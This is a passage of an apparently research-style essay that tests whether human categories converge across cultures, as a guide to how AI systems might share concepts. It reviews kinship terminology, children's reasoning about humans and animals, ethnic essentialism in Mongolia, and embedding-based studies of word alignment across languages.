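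Passmore and Jordan blame some of the failures on Murdock's types, which may lump together systems with different causes. This is plausible, though the theories they tested were mostly stated in terms of those types. Their results rule out a simple rule by which a society's customs determine its kin terms everywhere, but customs may still influence them.

*Systemic structure of kinship is shaped by evolutionary processes* compared 544 languages with simulated ones and found that how a language groups relatives in one generation helps predict, better than chance, how it groups them in another. For example, a language that separates father's brother from mother's brother may also separate their children. So languages can mix features from different types of kinship system, but the terms within a language are not independent of each other.

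### Differently grouped terms can be translatable

No single distinction appears in every kin term. Ngiyambaa, an Australian language, has one word for children of both sexes. Crow and Omaha systems ignore generation for some relatives. In Lau Fijian, a brother and sister call each other *weka*, which means "opposite-sex sibling". But we can explain all of these words using only ideas such as parent, child, sex, generation and relative age, which languages share but combine differently.

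The English pattern groups father's brother with mother's brother, while the Iroquois pattern groups father's brother with father, so neither is a finer version of the other. This is a problem for the "unique" version of the natural abstraction hypothesis if we apply it to the words themselves. It fits the "menu" version better, because the boundaries differ in an orderly way.

Translating a kinship term is easy for someone who knows where the person is in the family tree. *Representing Anthropological Knowledge* shows how to do it with simple computer rules that turn a position such as "father's brother" into the right term in each system. Working back from a term to a position is harder, because an English "uncle" could be a father's brother, a mother's brother or the husband of either parent's sister. Among our three men, however, two coarse vocabularies can each supply distinctions the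 other lacks. If a man is "uncle" in English and "father" in an Iroquois-type language, he must be the father's brother. A person who spoke both languages could therefore tell all three men apart, as the Sudanese pattern does.

Parenthood is a good candidate for a natural latent, so the natural latents theorem can help explain why another mind might have the relations that make this translation possible. The theorem doesn't help much with the words themselves, because knowing that a man is an "uncle" doesn't determine which Iroquois term applies to him.

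Suppose we have a large collection of pairs of people, each either a parent and child or unrelated. Let X₁ be how well a pair's DNA matches on half of their chromosomes, and X₂ how well it matches on the other half. Either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to show which kind of pair it is, so parenthood meets the redundancy condition. Once we know the kind of pair, X₁ gives very little further information about X₂, so parenthood also roughly meets the mediation condition. By the theorem, any latent variable that fully explains why X₁ and X₂ agree must also determine, to a close approximation, which pairs are parent and child.

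A mind that could identify parents, sex and order of birth could define the English "uncle" or the Iroquois word for "father" exactly, even if it would never have invented either word. It could also define the fifth grouping. Differences in kin terms therefore don't necessarily show that another mind can't grasp a concept. English speakers, for example, easily understand "mother's brother" even though English has no separate word for him.

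It is harder to know what a kin term implies than which relatives it refers to. Bena speakers in Tanzania and Lumasaaba speakers elsewhere in East Africa both use different words for a parent's same-sex and opposite-sex siblings. Among the Bena, the distinction separates cousins who may marry from those who may not. Lumasaaba speakers don't practise cross-cousin marriage, but a mother's brother or father's sister has an important part in a child's coming-of-age ceremony, and children traditionally inherited wealth through them. A system with a perfect family tree could apply both sets of words correctly without having any information about a Lumasaaba uncle's obligations to his sister's son.

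### Schneider's objection

The anthropologist David Schneider doubted that kinship is about genealogy in every society. In *A Critique of the Study of Kinship* (1984), he argued that his colleagues had projected a European and American belief, that blood is thicker than water, onto other societies. His main example was the Micronesian island of Yap. He had once translated two Yapese terms as "father" and "child", but came to think that the relationship depended on land and work. The younger person earned a place on the land by working it and looking after the older one, and could lose that place by failing to do so.

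Kinship can rest on other things too, such as adoption, being a godparent, breastfeeding, sharing food or naming someone. If Schneider is right, the agreement about parents and children described above may come partly from the researchers. Kinbank records each language's kinship terms on a grid of 115 basic genealogical positions, and Kemp and Regier's family trees are similar. A fieldworker who asks "What do you call your mother's brother?" will get a word for mother's brother, even if the speaker thinks of him mainly as the man who provides the cattle for a wedding.

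Passmore and colleagues defend the grid as a measuring tool. They accept that a description in a community's own terms can be simpler and closer to how its members think, but say that such descriptions are hard to compare across languages. This is reasonable, and the results give it some support. One of the five groupings of our three men never appears, and 12 types of sibling terms out of 4,140 cover almost every language. We would expect kin terms to look fairly haphazard on the grid if they had little to do with genealogy, so the grid must capture something speakers care about, or something closely correlated with it.

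Some critics of the genealogical account accept that kin terms and genealogy are closely connected. CSAC's *KAM*, which describes a computer program for modelling kin terms, denies that the terms are built on genealogical definitions. It treats them as a system of cultural symbols with its own logic, from which the genealogical definitions are entirely predictable. If so, a person could work out from the symbols which relatives each word covers, and the two accounts would disagree mainly about whether the symbols or the genealogical definitions come first.

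But this defence doesn't show that the shared relation is biological parenthood. English speakers apply the whole system of kinship terms to adoption, calling the adoptive mother's brother the child's uncle and her mother the child's grandmother, even when neither is genetically related to the child. The relation that societies share may therefore be a parent-like link, usually created by birth but sometimes by care, land or a ceremony.

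In most families, a child's genetic parents also raise the child, so it is hard to tell which sense of "parent" a learner has picked up. For an adopted child, a learner trained on DNA would pick out the birth mother, while one trained on records of who fed, named and raised the child would probably pick out the adoptive mother. The theorem doesn't imply that these two learners must agree, because they have seen different data. Fieldworkers could find out which sense a community's kinship terms follow by recording what people call their adoptive, foster and birth relatives, and checking whether genes or years of care predict the terms better.

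## How people classify people: humans among animals, ethnic groups, gender and race

A kin term gives someone's position relative to one other person, whereas a word such as "human", "woman" or "Kazakh" divides everyone into members and non-members. People can disagree about who belongs to such a category (membership), what to expect of someone just because they belong (inferred traits), and how much belonging ought to affect the way people treat them (moral weight). Two neighbours might agree that a girl is Kazakh, but disagree about whether she was therefore bound to be good with horses, and about whether her being Kazakh should matter when one neighbour's son wants to marry her.

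The convergence gradient is mainly a claim about membership, or where people draw the boundaries of their categories. Much of the research on categories of people instead measures what traits people infer about members, or what kind of category they think it is. So societies that think differently about ethnicity or gender may still sort people in much the same way.

### Whether "animal" includes humans

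The English word "animal" has a broad sense that includes humans, as in "animals have babies", and a narrow sense that excludes them, as in "don't eat like an animal". Medin, ojalehto and colleagues (2014), in *Relations*, report that the Indonesian word *hewan* has only the narrow sense, and that Indonesian has no name for the broad category. Czech has a word for each, *živočich* for all animals and *zvíře* for all except humans.

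Young English speakers prefer the narrow sense of "animal", which excludes humans. When researchers asked 5-year-olds to name all the animals they could think of, none mentioned people. Children of 3 and 5 overwhelmingly denied that humans are animals, and at 9 only about 40% agreed that the word could apply to a human. Indonesian children of 6 and 9 all refused to call a human *hewan*, the Indonesian word for "animal".

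These answers are about a word, and children know more about the subject than the answers show. According to *One animal among many?*, even preschool children understand that people and other animals are born, grow and die, and need air, water and food.

Medin's group also tested whether children have the broad concept before they use the word for it. An experimenter told children that a puppet called both a dog and a bird "blickets", then asked what else the puppet would call a blicket. Both 3- and 5-year-olds chose other animals, and were as unlikely to choose a human as a plant or a tool. When the two examples were a human and a dog, or a human and a bird, the 5-year-olds extended the word to people and animals alike, while the 3-year-olds answered at random. So 5-year-olds can use the broad category when the examples include a human, but they don't think of it first.

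Names seem to have some effect on which category comes to mind. In a sorting task, English-speaking children put humans and other animals in the same pile more often than Indonesian children did. They were also less likely than Indonesian children to say that plants are alive, although they were more likely to know that plants grow and die. Medin and Waxman's group attributes this to the two meanings of "animal", one that includes humans and one that excludes them. Children dislike giving one word two meanings, so they may take "alive" as the name for humans and animals together, which leaves plants out. As Medin and colleagues acknowledge, the cause could instead be that Indonesian has no name for the broad category, and testing Czech children might show which explanation is right.

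Whatever causes this variation, the narrow category lies wholly inside the broad one, and no language in these studies has a word that covers humans and dogs but not cats. The "menu" version of the natural abstraction hypothesis allows this kind of difference.

### Reasoning from people to other animals

In 1985 the psychologist Susan Carey reported a study in which she taught children in Boston that a human, a dog or a bee had something unfamiliar inside it, such as an omentum, and asked them a few days later what else had one. Children aged 4 and 5 generalised more from humans than from dogs or bees, even when similarity suggested otherwise. For example, they thought a bug was more likely to share a property with a person than with a bee. They also generalised more readily from people to dogs than from dogs to people. Carey concluded that young children understand living things by analogy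 with people, and must later reorganise their ideas to see humans as one animal among many.

Atran, Medin and colleagues (2001), in *Folkbiology Doesn’t Come from Folkpsychology*, gave a similar task to 46 children aged 4 and 5, 48 aged 6 and 7, and 24 adults in Yukatek Maya villages in Quintana Roo, Mexico. They told participants, for example, that dogs have something called "andro" inside them, and asked whether it was also inside other things, from people and deer to trees, mud, bicycles and the sun.

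Carey's theory predicts that humans will be the best starting point for children's inferences. In these villages, humans had the lowest average of the four starting points. Participants extended a property of dogs to about 7 of the things they saw, a property of bees to about 6, and a property of humans to fewer than 5. They extended a property from dogs to other mammals 95% of the time, but from humans to mammals only 57%.

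The youngest children matter most for Carey's theory, and their answers are less clear. They generalised to mammals as readily from humans as from peccaries, a kind of wild pig. But they extended properties of humans to 60% of mammals, and properties of peccaries to humans only 29% of the time, which looks like Carey's asymmetry. The asymmetry came mainly from the girls, who stay near the house and seldom see peccaries, and it disappeared when dogs were used instead. So familiarity seems a better explanation than a human-centred theory of biology. A study in Tokyo supports this, since children who raised goldfish generalised from goldfish as well as from humans.

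The 4- and 5-year-olds' generalisations from humans also didn't fall off reliably from mammals to trees, though they did from dogs. Atran and colleagues take this to mean that the children understand how other animals are related but aren't sure where people fit. (Children also extended human properties to the sun more than they extended any other animal's. In an earlier pilot study, young children had overwhelmingly thought that the sun watches people and is alive.)

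Adults in the same villages could differ as much as children in different countries. Men extended a property of dogs to humans 71% of the time, and women only 25%. The men hunt with dogs, while the women know them as household animals. With only about a dozen adults of each sex, the percentages are imprecise, but a gap this large between neighbours is a reason not to assume that the Maya share a single view of humans and animals.

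The procedure may have hidden some human-centred reasoning. Participants heard about several animals in random order, whereas each child in Carey's study heard about only one. In a study of English- and Indonesian-speaking children, most groups generalised from humans to other animals 67% of the time if humans came first, but only 37% if humans came later. Medin's group therefore followed Carey more closely, telling each child about only one animal and including a delay of a day or two. They tested 4- and 5-year-olds in three American communities, one of them Menominee, a Native American people.

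| Community | Generalised more from | Human to dog stronger than dog to human? |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | Humans | Yes |
| Rural European American | Dogs | Yes |
| Rural Menominee | Humans | No |

The urban children showed both of Carey's signs, while each rural group showed only one. An earlier study of Menominee children, which used several starting points, had found no special role for humans. The Yukatek children might also have relied on humans somewhat more if each had heard about only one animal.

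Younger urban children provide better evidence against a universal human-centred stage. Researchers were able to test 3-year-olds by having two puppets disagree about each question and asking the child which was right. The 3-year-olds generalised more from dogs than from humans, while urban 5-year-olds showed Carey's full pattern. If the pattern appears only between 3 and 5, it can't be where children start. Medin and colleagues think urban children learn it from their culture, which would include films where animals behave like people.

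These induction experiments all measured inferred traits. They used ordinary pictures of people to represent humans, so they couldn't have detected a disagreement about who is human.

### Peoples whose name means "human being"

People often claim that many societies call themselves by a word for "human being", and some conclude that those societies didn't think of outsiders as human. If this were right, it would be a very large disagreement about who counts as human.

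Some ethnic groups' names for themselves mean "people" or "human". "Inuit" is the plural of *inuk*, "person", and *ainu* means "human" in the language of the Ainu of northern Japan. But the literal meaning of a name doesn't show whom its speakers count as human. *Deutsch*, the German word for "German", goes back to a word meaning "of the people", and German speakers count people of other nationalities as human too.

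The word may have a broad sense and a narrow one, as "animal" does, and speakers may rely on context to tell whether it means "people" or "our people". The narrow sense could arise without anyone holding a view about outsiders. A community that lives mostly among its own members has little need of a name for itself until a stranger asks who they are, and "people" is a natural answer.

A fieldworker who wanted to know whom speakers class as human would have to find out what they call a foreign trader, a captive or an enemy's baby. Grammar might help, because some languages use different words for counting people and animals. If speakers counted strangers with the word for people, the fact that they called only themselves "the people" would be little evidence that they thought strangers weren't human.

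A refusal to call somebody human is hard to interpret. A parent who tells a child not to eat like an animal doesn't doubt that the child is human, and the rebuke works only because both of them know it. Someone who says that enemies aren't people may likewise be talking about what the enemies deserve. A group name that means "people" does suggest that the people who use it for themselves treat their own group as the standard example of a person, but many people whose group has a different kind of name probably do too.

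### Fact or convention in two American communities

Asking the same people about living kinds and social ones is a good way to test the convergence gradient. Rhodes and Gelman (2009) did this in *A developmental examination of the conceptual structure*, with 435 young people aged 5 to 18 from two American communities. They examined whether participants saw animal, artefact, gender and race categories as natural and objective, or as conventional categories that people elsewhere might reasonably draw differently.

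Even young children, like adults, saw animal categories as natural and artefact categories as more conventional. Views of gender and race depended on a combination of age and community. Children of 5 and 7 treated gender as a natural category in both the urban and the rural community, but views of social categories changed with age in different ways in the two communities.

This is roughly what the convergence gradient predicts, but artefacts are a complication. People broadly agreed that artefact categories are conventional, so a category can depend on convention without people disagreeing much about its status. Social categories were unusual because people disagreed about whether they were conventional.

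The study measures whether people think that category membership has an objectively correct answer, so it also doesn't show that the two communities sorted people differently. Two people can agree on who is a woman even if one thinks nature determines this and the other thinks convention does. Both communities are American, so we can't infer from their differences how much societies vary across the world.

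*How Culture Shapes the Early Development of Essentialist Beliefs*, a newer study, compares 531 children aged 3 to 6 in the United States and China. Essentialism, the belief that a category's members share an essence, emerged in both countries but took different forms. With age, American children came to believe more strongly that categories are fixed at birth and inflexible, but Chinese children did not. Chinese children believed more strongly that categories are objective and explain things about their members, and with age they saw the members as more alike.

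Children within one country can also believe that a social category is a matter of fact without believing that its members are born that way. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children aged 4 to 9 about an invented social group, using general statements of the form "boys like blue". Children of 4 and 5 thought it was no accident that members shared these traits, but assumed they had learned them. Older children thought the traits were inborn if biological and learned if cultural.

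*The development and diversity of religious cognition and behavior* describes a plan to ask children in several countries about religion, gender and wealth using a single task, which may allow wider comparisons.

### Who counts as a Kazakh

Researchers often test for belief in an inborn nature with a story about a baby who grows up among another kind (*Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*). *Boys will be boys; cows will be cows* (Taylor, Rhodes and Gelman, 2009) used such stories in two studies with a total of 456 participants. Children of 5 and 6 drew equally strong inferences from gender and animal species.

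Gil-White (2001), in *Are Ethnic Groups Biological “Species” to the Human Brain?*, examined the same idea in western Mongolia. He worked mainly with the Torguuds, a small group of Mongol herders with Kazakh neighbours. Kazakhs and Mongols there look much alike and herd the same animals, neither group ranks above the other, and both religions accept converts. Appearance and class would therefore not easily explain it if Torguuds thought of Kazakhs as different by birth.

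He asked about three children.

1. The first has a Kazakh father and a Mongol mother.
2. The second has the same parentage but grows up with Mongol customs and never sees another Kazakh apart from the father.
3. The third has two Kazakh parents, but a Mongol couple adopts the child before the age of one. The child grows up among Mongols and never learns of the adoption.

In 1997 Gil-White asked 59 Torguuds which ethnic group they would assign to children of mixed marriages and to an adopted child. He asked another 41 in 1998, and this time the adopted child had Mongol birth parents and Kazakh adoptive parents. Respondents generally assigned the children of mixed marriages to the father's group. Most assigned the adopted child to the birth parents' group, and more did so in 1998, when he asked the questions in random order.

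These questions are about membership. To learn about inferred traits, he asked 23 people who had judged membership by descent whether a Mongol child raised by Kazakhs would behave exactly like a Kazakh. Seventeen said the child would behave somewhat like a Mongol. Because he asked only people who had chosen descent, we can't conclude that three-quarters of Torguuds think this way. But the answers do show that many of those he asked meant more by "Mongol" than ancestry.

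Unlike the Torguuds, most of Gil-White's Kazakh respondents thought that an adopted child who became a Muslim and lived as a Kazakh was a Kazakh. At a party, a group of old Kazakh men gave this answer in chorus, and a circle of young men then protested. One said that such a girl would be "different inside" and pointed to his chest. Gil-White's Kazakh host held both views, that she was a real Kazakh and that she was a Mongol inside.

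So most Torguuds and some young Kazakh men consider the girl a Mongol, while the old men consider her a Kazakh. But almost everyone else in the district has two parents from one group and grew up in it, and all sides would presumably classify those people the same way. People do disagree about membership, but in the rare cases where descent and upbringing would place someone in different groups.

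### Are ethnic groups like species?

Gil-White thinks that people everywhere tend to treat ethnic groups as species, and that evolution is responsible. Members of an ethnic group usually marry each other, and children belong to their parents' group, as with animal species. On his account, these similarities first led people to apply their mental faculty for living kinds to ethnic groups by mistake. Natural selection then favoured the mistake, because members of a group do share many customs that outsiders can't see, and someone who generalised from one member to the rest would avoid harmful misunderstandings.

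The evidence for a comparison with species is weaker than the evidence that descent matters. Species isn't inherited from the father alone, since a mule has a donkey for a father and a horse for a mother but isn't a donkey. The Torguuds call a person of mixed ancestry *erliiz*, but they said the child in question was a Mongol *erliiz* rather than half of each. White Americans often describe themselves in fractions, such as half Irish and a quarter Italian. Under one rule in Nepal, a family become full members of a new caste after three generations of intermarriage. All these rules rely on descent, as Gil-White points out, but they can put the same child in different groups.

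Gil-White also compared ethnic groups with clans. He told 14 people the adoption story with two Torguud clans in place of Mongols and Kazakhs, and all of them said the child would be exactly like the adopting clan. He concluded that people attribute essences to ethnic groups but not to every group based on descent. But other people he had asked could name hardly any differences between the clans except speech and perhaps some wedding songs, so it isn't surprising that nobody thought the child would inherit the birth clan's traits.

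Gil-White's conversations are more suggestive. A young Torguud called Tsoloo insisted that upbringing determines everything, and was annoyed by people who disagreed. He also believed that members of another Mongol group, the Uryankhai, could cast curses. Gil-White asked Tsoloo whether he could do the same if he learned all their customs. Tsoloo said no, because only someone born to an Uryankhai can, and he thought an adopted Uryankhai child would have the power without knowing it. Gil-White infers that questionnaires underestimate how many people think in terms of essences. He may be right, but it was Gil-White who suggested to Tsoloo that the child was different "inside". A person could also believe that the power to curse is inherited without believing that character is.

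The anthropologist Rita Astuti replied that if people thought of ethnic groups as species, they would find intermarriage inconceivable, yet respondents easily answered the first question, which presupposes it. Their answers are also fair evidence that the Torguuds count Kazakhs as human. Astuti added that the Kazakh majority contradicted the claim that people everywhere assign ethnicity by descent, as did her own work with the Vezo of Madagascar. Gil-White can answer that conscious opinions hide different intuitions, as they did with Tsoloo. But the theory becomes hard to test if answers that fit it count as support, while those that don't are taken to show only that people are unaware of what they think.

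In her reply, Susan Gelman objected that the Mongol and Kazakh groups differ from the clans in several ways, including how sharp their boundaries are and how much their members have in common, and any of these could explain the result. She also listed categories that don't fit. Many people attribute an essence to gender, although men and women marry each other and brothers and sisters have the same parents. In a study in India, upper-caste adults thought that a person's caste would stay the same after a switch at birth, while low-caste adults tended towards social explanations. Both groups live under the same rules of marriage and descent, and presumably know equally well who belongs to which caste. They disagree about what membership involves, and low-caste people have good reason to doubt that their position is inborn.

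Atran also doubted that humans evolved a faculty for ethnic groups. He suspected that the faculty for living kinds is triggered by visible racial features, or by cultural markers designed to trigger it. He noted that believing a group is unified can make it so, because people conform to what others expect of the group, or force others to conform. Wentworth suggested that an arbitrary concept can become a natural one through this process. Ethnic groups would then be informative categories for any observer of that society, even though nothing about the people at birth had made them so.

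### From inferred traits to moral weight

Gil-White also uses his theory to explain ethnic hatred. On his account, outsiders keep breaking our rules, and if we think their behaviour comes from an inborn nature, we may decide they are bad people who can't improve. This would link inferred traits closely to moral weight.

The evidence for such a link is mixed. In *Essentialism promotes children's inter-ethnic bias*, 48 Jewish Israeli 6-year-olds each heard one of three stories, assigned at random. One presented being Jewish or Arab as inherited and permanent, another mentioned the two groups without this message, and the third was about the essences of animals. The paper concludes that essentialism promotes inter-ethnic bias in children, but only 16 children heard each story, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale.

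Other researchers have found weak or inconsistent links between essentialism and dislike of a group. *When the Minority Thinks “Essentially” Like the Majority* suggests one reason by separating the belief that a group's bodily features are inherited from the belief that its behaviour is inherited. Black participants distinguished the two when they thought about white people, and only the belief about behaviour predicted prejudice. A person can therefore think that group membership is inherited, and even that it shows in the body, without thinking less of anyone for it. Gil-White also cites his own experiments in which people who had something to lose sometimes favoured members of another ethnic group over their own.

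People can also treat a group badly without believing it has an essence. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer pointed out in his reply to Gil-White that children everywhere readily learn that if one member of a group attacks you, you can retaliate against another. This reasoning applies to any alliance, whatever its members have in common. He thinks another mental system, which evolved to avoid disease, explains why people feel disgust at contact with a despised caste.

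Some psychologists measure moral weight by asking people how human a group is. *The Emergence of Belief Attribution and Dehumanization Are Associated* reports that only children who understood that other people have beliefs considered another group less human than their own. The link weakened to marginal significance once the researchers controlled for how much the children liked each group. Being human does not normally come in degrees, so "less human" is an odd use of the category, and the children probably knew they were rating people. If so, their ratings are better evidence of whom they liked than of whom they thought was human.

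## Word meanings compared by computer in 41 languages

*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages by computer and found something close to the reverse of the convergence gradient. Words for numbers, times and relatives aligned best across languages, while words for natural kinds and everyday objects aligned less well. If this means that people share the concept of an aunt more fully than the concept of a dog, the inference from folk categories to AI systems fails at its first step. But the method compares how people use words in text, and gives little direct evidence about which things the words apply to.

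### How the method works

Thompson and colleagues used an algorithm called fastText, which learns from the Wikipedia articles in one language to predict which words appear near which others. It produces an embedding for each word, and words that appear near similar words get similar embeddings. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if the words are barely related.

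Each language's embeddings are learned from its own texts, so comparing an English embedding directly with a French one is meaningless. The researchers instead compared each word's relations to its neighbours. They took their meanings from NorthEuraLex, a database of dictionary translations for languages of northern Eurasia, in which English "dog", French *chien* and Finnish *koira* all express one meaning. The calculation for "dog" in English and French goes as follows.

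1. Find the 100 words on the list that are most similar to "dog" in English.
2. Translate them into French and measure how similar each translation is to *chien*.
3. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of similarities. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they are unrelated.
4. Start again from the 100 nearest neighbours of *chien*, and average the two correlations.

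The alignment of "dog" between English and French is an average. The overall alignment of a meaning is the average of its alignments over all the language pairs that have data.

"Beautiful" and *beau* align badly. In English the closest neighbours of "beautiful" are "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51), but their French translations are much less similar to *beau* (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20). The closest neighbours of *beau* are *frère* ("brother") and *père* ("father"), probably because *beau-frère* means "brother-in-law" and *beau-père* means "father-in-law". So the low alignment score doesn't show that French speakers have an unusual idea of beauty.

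### "Uncle" and "dog" in two invented languages

Suppose the words for "dog" in languages A and B cover exactly the same animals. A's word for "uncle" covers the brothers of either parent, but B follows the Iroquois pattern, so its word covers only a mother's brother. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic short, that each word has four neighbours instead of 100, and that these are the same four in both languages.

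| Word | Neighbour | Similarity in A | Similarity in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncle | aunt | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Uncle | brother | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Uncle | house | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Uncle | bread | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dog | cat | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dog | friend | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Dog | sheep | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Dog | hunt | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The average similarity for "uncle" is 0.5 in both languages. The deviations from this average are 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3 in A, and 0.2, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.2 in B. The products of the paired deviations add up to 0.24, and the squared deviations add up to 0.26 in each language, so the correlation is 0.24 / 0.26 ≈ 0.92. The same calculation for "dog" gives 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40.

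"Uncle" therefore aligns much better than "dog", even though the words for "dog" refer to exactly the same animals and the words for "uncle" do not all refer to the same relatives. Speakers of A write about dogs as companions, while speakers of B write about them in connection with sheep and hunting.

In A, "aunt" is closer to "uncle" than "brother" is, but in B the order is reversed. "House" and "bread" also swap places. The correlation is high only because both kin words are far closer to "uncle" than the other two words are. A word in a tight, well-separated group will tend to score well by this method, even if the order within the group differs between languages.

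### The ranking of 21 domains

Thompson and colleagues sorted the meanings into 21 domains and ranked them by average alignment.

| Rank | Domains, from best aligned to worst |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Quantity, time, kinship |
| 4–7 | Miscellaneous function words, animals, sense perception, the physical world |
| 8–14 | Cognition, food and drink, possession, spatial relations, speech and language, the body, social and political relations |
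| 15–21 | Emotions and values, clothing and grooming, agriculture and vegetation, the modern world, motion, basic actions and technology, the house |

The ranking contradicts the convergence gradient less than the headline result suggests. Kinship ranks above animals, but animals rank fifth, well above social and political relations and above emotions and values. Agriculture and vegetation, the domain with most of the plants, ranks seventeenth, which is a clearer problem for the gradient.

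Where animals rank also depends on the method. *Quantifying Semantic Alignment Across Languages*, an earlier study of 55 languages by Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, also found quantity, time and kinship at the top, but listed animals among the domains that varied substantially. That study used 40 neighbours and compared only those that appeared on both languages' lists. A statistical model, about 70% accurate, assigned many of the meanings to domains, and the kinship words included "woman" and "you".

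In the 2020 study, "dog" had an alignment score of 0.37, "wind" 0.38, "water" 0.28, and "feather" and "branch" only 0.12. Common words for numbers, times and relatives scored between 0.49 and 0.84. Even two collections of text in the same language don't align perfectly, which provides a benchmark for these scores. When the researchers compared embeddings from two English collections, the average alignment was 0.53, with 0.98 for "thirty" and zero for "rustle".

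So 0.37 is quite high for "dog", as Thompson and colleagues point out. The benchmark also varies so much from word to word that part of the ranking could reflect how reliably the method measures each kind of word. A fairer comparison would divide each word's between-language score by its within-English score. If "feather" scored as low between two English collections as between English and Finnish, its low score would not be evidence that English and Finnish speakers understand the word differently.

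Thompson and colleagues attribute the close alignment of the top-ranked groups of words to their internal structure. A few dimensions, such as sex and generation, organise the words for close relatives. Once a society counts in tens or divides the year into twelve months, that system also determines how the words relate to each other. Danish supports this explanation because it now counts in tens but keeps some number words from an older system based on twenties, such as *tres* (60), "three times twenty", and *halvfjerds* (70), "three and a half times twenty". These words align slightly but reliably less well with other languages than other Danish number words do.

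The seven-day week and the twelve-month calendar are human conventions. High alignment for "Tuesday" shows that a convention has spread, and we can't infer from it that an isolated community would have developed the same concept.

### Checks against human judgments

In earlier research, people had rated how similar 201 pairs of Dutch and English translations were in meaning. Their ratings correlated with alignment at 0.33, which rose to 0.60 when Thompson and colleagues averaged the pairs within 15 domains. For 192 Japanese and English pairs, the correlation was 0.29. The alignment scores are therefore a better guide to domains than to single words, for which the correlations were weak.

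The researchers also used 750 pictures that speakers of six languages had named. All the Spanish speakers called a clothes hanger *percha*, while 77% of the English speakers said "hanger" and only 33% of the Italians gave the most common Italian answer, *appendino*. Words for pictures that people named less consistently tended to align less well, but the correlation was just 0.17. Naming pictures is the nearest thing in the study to a test of extension, and alignment accounts for only about 3% of the variation in it. (It isn't a very close test, since it measures whether people choose the same word for one picture and not everything they would apply the word to.)

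### Culture, geography and shared ancestry

Word meanings aligned better between two languages if their speakers had similar cultures or lived near each other, or if the languages had a recent common ancestor. Thompson and colleagues measured culture by 92 traits that have nothing to do with language, such as where couples live after marriage. Cultural similarity still predicted alignment after they controlled for geography and ancestry, and together the three factors explained about 36% of the variation in alignment between language pairs.

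Although kinship ranked high, its words still aligned better between societies with similar settlements and communities (a correlation of 0.28). Animal words aligned better between societies that made their living in similar ways (0.29), as we would expect if herders and city dwellers write about dogs differently. The animal result doesn't show that people in these societies disagree about which animals are dogs.

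The researchers argue that low alignment isn't just noise, because alignment correlates with cultural similarity. This is convincing for animals and food, but less so for the worst-aligned domains. The correlation was weakest in motion, basic actions, emotion and cognition, and motion and basic actions are two of the three domains with the lowest alignment. Verbs such as "move" appear in so many contexts that their neighbours may be hard to estimate.

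An earlier study used a different measure, comparing the sets of meanings that share one word, as "seven" and "week" share *hét* in Hungarian. It found almost no effect of culture or geography. Thompson and colleagues also found no cultural effect when they used this kind of measure. The choice of measure therefore affects how universal meanings seem, even among measures of how words relate to each other.

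### Agreement within domains and between them

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, compared 35 languages using 10,000 words from across the vocabulary. They measured the distance between every pair of words (about 50 million pairs), not just between each word and its nearest neighbours. Then they grouped the words into clusters by their embeddings and tested whether distances were more consistent across languages within a cluster, such as "earth" to "sun", or between clusters, such as astronomy to religion.

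The languages agreed more about distances within clusters than between them. The correlation between languages was higher within clusters by 0.038 on average for Wikipedia, and by 0.058 for a second set of texts, 38,500 short English essays by people with 35 different native languages. The essay writers all used English words and answered the same set of questions, so bad translations or different topics cannot easily explain the result. The differences are small, but they appeared consistently across languages.

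This helps to explain the modest score for "dog". NorthEuraLex has only about 47 animals, so more than half of the 100 nearest neighbours of "dog" must come from other domains, where languages agree less. Most neighbours of "aunt" must also come from other domains, because there are only about 26 kinship words. But if kinship words are much closer to each other than to anything else, as in the invented example, that gap alone will keep the correlation high.

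Lewis and colleagues also found that concrete words aligned better than abstract ones, whereas Thompson and colleagues, who also analyzed Wikipedia text, had found no relationship. When Lewis and colleagues divided words into ten groups by concreteness, concreteness correlated with alignment at 0.82 for Wikipedia and 0.78 for the essays. They attribute the difference between the studies to their much larger sample of words and their use of all the distances between words. That is plausible, but their description of the reanalysis is confusing because it mentions a negative relationship between concreteness and alignment, the opposite of their main finding.

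### Retests with multilingual models

Later studies have used models trained on many languages at once. *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* (2024) applied the neighbour method to 16 languages with mBERT, a model whose embedding for a word depends on the sentence around it. Quantity, time and kinship again aligned best. Correlations between different versions of the method were as high as 0.93 for domains but only about 0.5 for single words. The study tests whether the result holds with a different type of embedding, but not with a different choice of words, because it also used the NorthEuraLex list.

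Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, used a different list, of 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. They ranked the similarities between concepts within each language, then correlated the rankings.

| Model | Socio-cultural concepts | Nature and motion |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| XLM-R | 0.08 | 0.02 |

(The paper gives one minus these correlations.) The names of the groups are misleading, so the result may not contradict the gradient as directly as it seems to. "Socio-cultural" includes numerals, colours and time, while kinship is in a "biological core" with body parts. "Nature and motion" mixes animals with verbs of movement, which had scored poorly in the earlier work, so the animals may not be responsible for its low score. All the correlations are close to zero, although every group scored higher than 2,000 random shufflings of the concept labels.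 The researchers gave the models single words without a surrounding sentence, which may have made the embeddings less informative.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) measured how close the translations of 101 concepts in 135 languages were to each other in a translation model that places all its languages in one space. Translations of nouns for people were the most similar, at 0.77, followed by natural phenomena at 0.72, while pronouns and words such as "this" were the least similar, at 0.45. But Meta trained this model to translate, which encourages similar embeddings for words with the same translation. Its similarity scores are therefore weaker evidence of shared concepts than similar patterns in models that learned each language separately.

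None of these studies asked people for new judgments. Wang and colleagues predict that human ratings would show the same contrast between domains, but they haven't tested it. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) points out that when texts from different places are compared, embeddings can differ because of the genre, period or topics of the training text, even if speakers mean the same thing. However, Thompson and colleagues got a similar ranking of domains from film subtitles and from a wider collection of web pages.

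### Why the bird lists give a different answer

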